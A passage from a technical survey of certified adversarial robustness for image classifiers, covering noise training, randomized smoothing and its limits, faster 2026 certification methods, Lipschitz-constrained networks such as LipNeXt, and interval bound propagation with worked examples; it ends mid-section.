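| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 96.59% | 46.34% |

Noise training kept nearly all of the clean accuracy. Each pass through the data took three seconds, the same as ordinary training, compared with 30 seconds for adversarial training. But noise training gave no measurable protection against AutoAttack. The benchmark's five vision transformers, a different architecture, also scored 0.0% after training on uniform noise. Adversarial training protected against random noise better than training on that noise did.

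These AutoAttack figures come from training with uniform noise within ±8/255, whose standard deviation is about 0.018, well below the 0.05 used in the 2017 defence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on Gaussian noise, but tested it only against random perturbations. It did better than the network trained on uniform noise but worse than the adversarially trained one. Under Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.1, the Gaussian-trained network kept 83.42% of its correct answers, while the adversarially trained network kept 94.5%.

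Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested Gaussian augmentation against two strong attacks, PGD and AutoPGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size). They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They mainly studied noise inside the network. They measured how the units of a hidden layer change together when an attack perturbs the input, then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer and retrained the layers after it.

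Accuracy depended heavily on the direction of the noise. Under AutoPGD with ε = 0.16, the network without noise had 0% accuracy. Noise of equal strength in every direction raised this to 4%, and noise of the same average strength that followed the attack's pattern raised it to 33%. This fits the flat-boundary argument, because noise concentrated in the dangerous directions reaches the boundary far more often.

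Ordinary Gaussian augmentation with σ = 0.45 did about as well against weak and moderate attacks as patterned noise in the later layers. Against strong attacks, it did worse than patterned noise in the second layer. PGD adversarial training was more effective than patterned noise, keeping 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, while patterned noise kept 57%.

These results are more favourable to noise than those of Carlini and Wagner or *PRBench*, but they do not measure noise training alone, because Preble and colleagues also added noise when they evaluated the networks. Random noise at prediction time can make an attacker's gradients unreliable. It can also stabilise predictions if the defender averages over many noisy copies of the input.

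## Averaging predictions over noise to obtain a guarantee

Randomized smoothing takes a network trained on Gaussian noise and builds from it a classifier with a proven stable region around each input. The network, called the base classifier f, classifies many noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that wins the vote:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ξ) = c ), where ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

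N(0, σ²I) means independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

Noise training alone failed because the network still classified a single point, which an attacker could move into a nearby region of wrong answers that random noise almost never hits. In a vote over noisy copies of the input, almost no copies land in such a region. To change the result, the attacker has to shift all the noisy copies until another class gets the most votes, and a short shift changes the vote shares only a little. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector has length 13.9, while most perturbations that the guarantee covers are shorter than 1.

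The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise at the level σ that the vote will use.
2. Classify a few noisy copies of the input (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
3. Classify a much larger fresh set of noisy copies (they used 100,000) and compute from the votes a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy receives the candidate class.
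4. If p is above one half, return the class with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ from earlier. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32 in the ℓ2 norm. The second and third steps need separate samples because a class chosen because it did well in one set of votes tends to have an inflated share in that set.

### Why the radius holds

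Suppose class A wins a share of at least p of the votes at the image x, and an attacker then adds a perturbation δ. To find how far A's share could fall, Cohen and colleagues considered every base classifier that gives A at least p at x, and asked under which one A loses the most votes.

The shift makes some noisy points more likely and others less likely. At a point z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

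exp( ( δ · (z − x) − ½‖δ‖² ) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ. The worst classifier for A gives A the points with the lowest ratios, since those lose the most probability, until they add up to a share of p. These points fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to test between two hypotheses.

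In this worst case, the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, and after the shift A's share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.2 can reduce A's share to 68% at worst, and one of length 0.32 to 50%.

This is the flat-boundary formula from the previous section, with an error rate of μ = 1 − p. There it gave only an estimate of the distance to the nearest error, because real boundaries curve. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so here the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input where the vote changes. The proof holds for any base classifier, regardless of its architecture or training.

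The bound is also tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose vote changes under that perturbation, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the shares alone. For a particular network, the certified radius may still be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional classifier whose vote is the same everywhere, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

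With more than two classes, an upper bound on the runner-up's share can increase the radius:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

If the winner has 60% of the votes and no rival has more than 10%, this formula gives 0.19 at σ = 0.25, while the simpler one gives 0.06. Cohen and colleagues used the simpler one, which assigns all the remaining votes to a single rival.

### The number of votes

The procedure never learns the exact vote share, so the radius depends on the number of noisy copies as well as on the network. The limit is easiest to see when all n votes agree. At an error rate of α, the lower bound on p is then α^(1/n), the share at which n votes would still all agree with probability α. At α = 0.001, this gives:

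| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy copies adds less to the radius than the last. On a graph of certified accuracy against radius, the curve therefore falls gradually and then drops to zero at the largest radius that the number of copies can certify, even if the network is stable at much larger radii. Sampling error matters less when the votes are more evenly split. With 90% of the votes for one class, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.28 and 100,000 copies certify about 0.32, which is close to the radius if the true share were known to be 0.9.

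Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network. With a ResNet-50, they needed 110 seconds for one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They certified only 500 ImageNet images because the usual test set of 50,000 would have taken more than 1,500 hours on one card.

Returning a class without a radius takes much less computation. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy. The system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

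### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ raises the radius for any given vote share, but it also hides more of the image and so lowers the share. Papers on this method report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies to at least a stated radius. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the trade-off:

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
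|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images, so even the lowest noise level in the table costs about nine points. (They also report 19% at radius 2.0 and print σ = 0.50 beside it. With 100,000 votes, that noise level cannot certify beyond 1.91, so the figure presumably belongs to σ = 1.00.)

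A vote is of little use if the base network has not trained on noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested the standard procedure on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. At radius 0, which requires only a correct majority, it classified and certified 63.4% of images with noise training but only 8.4% without it, below the 10% expected from random guessing. The guarantee is valid in both cases, but an ordinary network's votes on very noisy images are mostly wrong or divided.

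A defender fixes the noise level before deployment and uses it for every input, so they must decide in advance which radii matter. Higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56 × 56 image becomes a 4 × 4 block in a 224 × 224 image, averaging each block cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate four times the σ. Cohen and colleagues used a version of this argument to explain why the formula can remain useful in high dimensions even though it does not include the number of pixels.

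### A guarantee with a failure rate

The certificate is probabilistic. At α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance for each image that an unlucky sample of votes produces too large a radius, so one should expect at most ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this failure rate by deriving deterministic certificates from a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

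The 0.1% limit on the failure rate applies to every input separately, including one that an attacker has chosen, because the only randomness is in the noise that the defender draws. Tightening the limit also has little effect on the radius. When 100,000 votes all agree, lowering the limit from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The limits on what the certificate covers matter more in practice:

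- It guarantees that the prediction stays the same, which is no help if the prediction was wrong to begin with.
- It describes the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, while a working system uses a finite sample. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain most of the time. Applications that need an answer for every input may find this almost as harmful as an error.
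- It applies to the input that the system receives. If someone has already perturbed that input by less than the certified radius, the original would have received the same class. If the perturbation was larger, the certificate says nothing about the original.

### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 distances, whereas much of the literature measures attacks in the ℓ∞ norm. A change of ε to each of d values has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, so the radius of 0.32 from the example protects against changes of up to 0.0058 per colour value, or about 1.5/255.

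For a 32 × 32 colour image, covering the common budget of 8/255 per value would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.25, the certified radius is only 0.95 even when all 100,000 votes agree. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388, so the ImageNet radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one brightness level in every value. The same radius allows larger changes in fewer places. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a radius of 1.0, which allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel value, 25 levels in 100 values or 8 levels in 1,000 values.

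A better proof for Gaussian noise cannot fix this, because the region that vote shares alone can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Other kinds of noise do not solve it either. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is no better than the conversion from Gaussian smoothing.

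*Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to all noise distributions. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε for a given gap between the top two classes, the standard deviation of the noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to ε√d. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ε√d is 1.74, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar limit for any certificate that uses only the class probabilities under noise.

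The limits set by these theorems could be avoided in two ways. A certificate could use more information about the base classifier than its vote shares, or images could contain enough repeated detail for the classifier to tolerate stronger noise. In the example of the 4 × 4 blocks, the tolerable σ and √d both grow fourfold, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. A radius that was too small at low resolution therefore remains too small at higher resolution.

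### From the first certificates to diffusion models

The first certificate for ImageNet came from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018). Differential privacy is a method of adding randomness to a calculation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a perturbation within the budget can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of eᵃ plus a small amount b, then the prediction is stable whenever

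(top class's average score) > e²ᵃ · (best rival's average score) + (1 + eᵃ) · b

They placed a small autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, in front of an existing ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, rather than retraining the whole classifier. They added the noise after the autoencoder's first layer. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and they certified 59% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.09. With stronger noise, they certified 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.2, but clean accuracy fell to 57.7%.

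Real attacks did much less damage than these certificates allow for. The first network kept more than 60% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that averaged its gradients over 20 noise draws, compared with 11% for the undefended network. The method did less well against small changes to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack fell to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 22%.

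Part of the gap between the certified radius and the size of the perturbations that attacks needed came from a loose proof. With σ = 0.25, noise added directly to the image and 90% of the votes for one class, the condition of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies a radius of at most about 0.10. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound that raises this to about 0.26. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.32, the largest radius that anyone can prove from that vote share.

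Once the formula was tight, further gains had to come from base classifiers that classify noisy images more accurately. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. They attacked the smoothed classifier by averaging the network's predicted probabilities over several noisy copies of an image and following the gradient of the average. They then trained the base network on noisy versions of the resulting images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. The certification step did not change, so the guarantee does not depend on how strong the training attack was.

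Another approach, denoised smoothing, removes the noise before classification. Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) so that a defender could certify an existing classifier without retraining it. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier f. Since the theorem holds for any f, the denoiser's mistakes can reduce the votes for the correct class but don't invalidate the certificate.

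In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as a much better denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise at many strengths. They found the model's step that matches σ, rescaled each noisy copy to suit that step, removed the noise in one pass and gave the result to a standard classifier. Without training either model further, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best. Each vote takes more computation, because the noisy copy has to pass through a large diffusion model as well as the classifier.

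### Faster certificates in 2026

Much recent work tries to reduce the number of noisy copies. The safest savings come from better statistics. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voracek, 2024) uses confidence bounds that remain valid if sampling stops early. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, this cut the average time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 changed little, from 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet. Each input keeps its own guarantee because the votes still come from the base classifier.

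Lin and colleagues went further with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which does not classify any noisy copies. It approximates the network's last hidden layer as a linear function around the clean image. Gaussian noise in the image then produces approximately Gaussian noise in the logits, with a spread that the method calculates from the function's slopes. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little compute, and counts how often each class has the highest probability. It then puts the resulting lower bound into the usual radius formula.

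The reported results are striking, especially as the base networks had no noise training:

| Method, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | Seconds per image, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes, no noise training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 9.8 / 123.5 |
| Real votes, noise training | 63.4% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 9.8 / 123.5 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 75.2% | 58.2% | 0.7 / 10.8 |

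On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the time per image with a compact network fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile if both describe the same smoothed classifier. When the base network has no noise training, real sampling gives a correct majority for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the approximation certifies 85.4%. The linear step is the likely cause. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7, and slopes measured at the clean image poorly predict the network's behaviour that far away. The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples, but not the error from replacing the network with a linear approximation. The bound that Lin and colleagues prove on the gap between the Gaussian and Dirichlet approximations does not cover this error either.

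These radii are therefore estimates for a simplified model of the network, and they lack the guarantee that makes smoothing valuable. The method chooses a class using an ordinary network's logits and slopes at a single point, so an attacker can target it in the usual way. When Carlini and Wagner tested the 2017 noise-training defence, they also attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and reached randomly chosen wrong classes with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 0.56. The claim that 75.2% of predictions on a similar kind of network are stable to a distance of 1.0 needs to be tested with a direct attack. Even if the estimates are accurate, the ImageNet result at radius 0.5 is below the 71% that diffusion denoising reached with real votes in 2022.

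### What a learned surrogate does to the guarantee

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. For each training image, they run 10,000 noisy copies through the base classifier and record each class's share of the votes. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they retrain only its final part to reproduce the recorded shares. Certifying a new image then takes one pass through the surrogate. Preparing the training data takes a lot of computation, so the method needs less computation overall than 10,000 votes per image only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

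The surrogate can overestimate the winning class's share of the votes, so Park and colleagues correct it with conformal calibration, a method of setting error margins from held-out examples. They compare the surrogate's predictions with real votes on a calibration set and choose an offset large enough to cover the overestimate in all but an allowed fraction of cases. The system subtracts this offset from the surrogate's top probability and uses the result in the radius formula.

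This changes the meaning of the failure rate. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the limit of 0.1% applies to each input and depends only on the random noise. In RRISE, the limit applies to an average over inputs that resemble the calibration set. For a particular image, the surrogate is either right or wrong, and running it again gives the same answer. The main experiments also allow a failure rate of 25% for both RRISE and the sampling methods it is compared with.

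Stricter limits are possible, but the offset soon becomes too large. An image can be certified only if the surrogate's top probability exceeds one half plus the offset. The CIFAR-100 results, for small images in 100 classes, show the effect:

| Allowed failure rate | Offset | Top probability needed | Reported certified accuracy at radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.16 | above 0.66 | 33.91% |
| 10% | 0.44 | above 0.94 | 33.91% |
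| 5% | 0.57 | above 1.07 | 33.91% |
| 1% | 0.76 | above 1.26 | 33.91% |

At failure rates of 5% and below, the condition cannot be met, so the true certified accuracy is zero. The reported figure is the same in every row, which suggests that Park and colleagues calculated it without the offset. Their main claim, that RRISE stays within 0.84 percentage points of real sampling, rests on the same figures, so it is doubtful for CIFAR-100. The claim is more plausible for CIFAR-10, where the offset at a 25% failure rate is much smaller, at 0.02.

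Attacks create a more basic problem, because conformal calibration assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, and deliberately perturbed images do not. Even a correct certificate for the clean image guarantees only that the real vote would stay the same for nearby images. The deployed system returns the answer of the surrogate, an ordinary network that classifies a single point, and a perturbation could change that answer without changing the real vote. RRISE may be a way to estimate, with little computation, how stable the vote is on ordinary inputs, but a system that has to resist attacks would still need to compute the real vote.

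### Discarding some of the votes

Some smoothing systems discard certain noisy copies before counting, such as those on which the base classifier has low confidence. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can make the usual radius false. Suppose the system discards nine out of ten copies, and one class wins 90% of the rest. Only 9% of all noisy copies were both kept and assigned to that class, and the half-space proof applies to this share. Using p = 0.9 instead ignores that the fraction of copies the filter keeps can change as the attacker moves the image.

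They give a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier's confidence is above 0.9, so the remaining points are those below −1, which vote for the first class, and those above 1, which vote for the second. At the input −0.1, the first class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away.

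One remedy is to count discarded copies in the total. The general formula then uses the share of all copies that the system kept and assigned to each class. In the counterexample, this gives a radius of exactly 0.1. In the example with nine out of ten copies discarded, the shares are 9% for the winner and at most 1% for any rival. With σ = 0.25, the valid radius is 0.12, whereas the formula would give 0.32 for p = 0.9. The correction needs no extra passes through the network and leaves the predictions unchanged.

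The usual formula remains valid for a fixed filter if the filter keeps a convex set of points, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other filters, Khilji and colleagues derive a second valid radius from a bound on how widely the remaining copies spread. On a test set similar to CIFAR-10, with a filter chosen to satisfy that bound, this method certified more images than counting the discarded copies did. They also tested AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter, and found inputs whose predicted class changed inside the radius the usual formula gave.

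## Building networks whose outputs cannot change quickly

Randomized smoothing yields a certificate because the vote changes slowly as the input moves. Designers can also build a network whose own logits change slowly. One pass through such a network gives a prediction and a certified radius, with no sampling and no failure rate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, splits the problem into building a network with a known Lipschitz constant and training it to produce large logit gaps.

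### Multiplying the layers' constants

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, as in the earlier bound for ReLU networks. This product is usually far larger than the network's actual constant. Ten layers of constant 2 allow a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but the network reaches it only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose that every odd layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and every even layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, but the layers cancel in pairs, so the ten layers leave the input unchanged.

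Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, gives tighter bounds than the product of the layers' constants. However, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that it scales poorly when one program covers the whole network. The CLEVER score estimates a local constant from sampled gradients, but it doesn't give a guaranteed bound because the sample can miss the steepest point.

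A tighter bound can't help a network whose outputs really do change quickly. Designers therefore usually limit every layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, so that the product of these limits is 1 at any depth.

### Layers that preserve length

In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, the most W can stretch any vector. Dividing W by this value brings the constant down to 1, but then only vectors in the most-stretched direction keep their length. If another direction has a singular value of 0.5, ten such layers shrink vectors in that direction by a factor of 1,024. The logits may then hardly differ between inputs, and the certificates become too small to use.

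Orthogonal matrices avoid this. They satisfy WᵀW = I, so all their singular values are 1, and they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

The activation function matters for the same reason. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative values to zero and blocks their gradient. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups. For the pair (−2, 3), ReLU returns (0, 3), while GroupSort returns (3, −2). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. ReLU is still usable in some designs. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

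Attention, the central operation of transformers, does not fit this scheme because it multiplies the input by functions of that same input, so its slope has no upper limit. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From a logit gap to a certified radius

Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the logits by a vector Δ. If the network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, Δ is no longer than δ. The gap between the right class y and a rival j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, the gap falls most when the right logit drops and the rival's rises by the same amount, ‖Δ‖₂/√2 each. The gap therefore falls by at most √2‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change while

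‖δ‖₂ < (z_y − z_j) / √2

where j is the strongest rival. For a network with constant L, the radius is also divided by L.

A logit gap of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35. The usual test radius in this literature is 36/255, or 0.14, which needs a gap of only 0.2. This target is modest, because a perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. Covering all perturbations within the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would take a gap of 2.46.

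Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a logit gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can close it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a gap of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of 0.24.

Small gaps are a problem for standard training. A gap of 0.5 between two classes gives the right one a probability of just 62%, so cross-entropy still penalises images that already have a sufficient radius. Many training methods therefore use a loss tied to the certificate, such as max(0, √2ε − gap), which reaches zero once the image has a certified radius of ε.

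### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept weight matrices close to orthogonal by adding a correction after each training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This correction turns a singular value s into s + βs(1 − s²), so values below 1 grow and values above 1 shrink. With the β of 0.0003 that Cisse and colleagues used for CIFAR, one correction lowers a singular value of 1.2 by less than 0.0002. The values ended up tightly concentrated around 1, though the method did not force them to equal 1. Cisse and colleagues also replaced the sum of two branches in residual networks with a weighted average, because the sum of two branches with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a constant of 2.

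They tested the networks only against FGSM and reported no certificates. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations 1% as long as the image vector, accuracy under attack rose from 44.62% to 55.41%, and clean accuracy rose by about a point. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations about twice as long, accuracy under attack rose only from 67.21% to 69.10%, while adversarial training on one-step perturbations reached 84.87%. None of these figures is good evidence of stability, because networks trained on FGSM can fall to 0% accuracy against PGD.

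Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama raised two objections in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The layer constraints in Parseval networks did not account for batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output, so they did not control the Lipschitz constant of a network that used it. A small constant is also not enough, because scaling down all the logits reduces it without making any prediction more stable. Training therefore has to enlarge the gap between logits relative to the constant.

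### LipNeXt

Later designs made the constraint exact. Cayley layers (2021) learn an unrestricted matrix θ, form A = θ − θᵀ, and use as weights the matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL, 2022) rescale the weights so that no singular value exceeds 1. SLL (2023) builds the constraint into a residual layer, and BRONet (2025) constructs orthogonal layers from reflections. All of them recompute the constrained weights throughout training, and for convolutions Cayley layers and BRONet also need Fourier transforms.

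In LipNeXt (January 2026), Hu and colleagues remove most of this work. They start with orthogonal matrices and multiply each one by a small rotation at every training step, which keeps it orthogonal. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Because the steps are small, they replace it with the first few terms of its series, such as I + Δ + ½Δ². This leaves small errors, so once per epoch they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

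They also removed convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image. Each LipNeXt block therefore works as follows:

1. Add a learned value for each position, then mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
2. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
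3. Undo the first mixing and apply a second orthogonal matrix and a bias.
4. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

The shifts are the only way for information to move between positions. Without them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results without extra training images:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
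|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The small LipNeXt matches BRONet's clean accuracy and certifies more images at every radius, but AOL and SLL still certify more than LipNeXt at 108/255.

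Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks on ImageNet for two radii. With 2 billion parameters, LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The best earlier result, BRONet's 40.7%, used 86 million parameters and extra generated images, so LipNeXt gained only 0.5 percentage points with more than 20 times as many parameters. At radius 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier 51-million-parameter network. Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% at that radius in 2019 by voting over randomly sampled noisy copies of each image. Methods that avoid sampling and its 0.1% failure rate still have much lower certified accuracy at larger radii.

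Errors in the program that computes the certificate can also make it invalid. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. The researchers who did the check exploited flaws in the code to make it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial perturbations existed within that distance. The power method is a common source of error because it approaches the largest singular value from below. If it stops early, the computed Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius is too large.

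LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, so rounding matters there too. If each of 32 layers had a Lipschitz constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the product of the constants would be about 1.37, and the radius actually guaranteed would be 27% smaller than the reported one.

### Interval bound propagation

The ℓ2 certificate is a poor fit for attacks that change every pixel slightly. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from an ℓ∞ budget, which lets each pixel value lie anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. It then calculates, layer by layer, an interval containing every value each unit could take. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows why a proof is useful. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to change a network's answer on a handwritten 8 at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a permitted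 change that made the network classify it as a 2.

For a linear layer, an interval with centre μ and radius r becomes one with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so the method simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

A network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. A layer computes a₁ = x₁ − x₂ and a₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the logit gap is ReLU(a₂) − ReLU(a₁). The gap is 0.5 on the clean input.

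| Unit | Centre | Radius | Interval | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| a₂ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The gap is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which proves that the prediction holds. The true minimum is 0.3. IBP underestimates it because it combines the lowest a₂, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest a₁, which requires x₁ = 0.7. With a budget of 0.15, its lower bound is −0.1 and the proof fails, although the true gap never falls below 0.2.

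Linear relaxations keep track of such dependencies. CROWN, a widely used one, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. When a₁ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, ReLU(a₁) is at most 0.75(a₁ + 0.1). Substituting this into the gap gives a lower bound in terms of the inputs:

0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575

Its minimum within the budget of 0.1 is 0.25, close to the true 0.3. With a budget of 0.15, the same calculation gives 0.1, so the proof succeeds where IBP's failed.

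*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the intermediate intervals and a linear relaxation only for the final gap. This requires much less computation than relaxing every layer separately.

### Training a network to suit its proof

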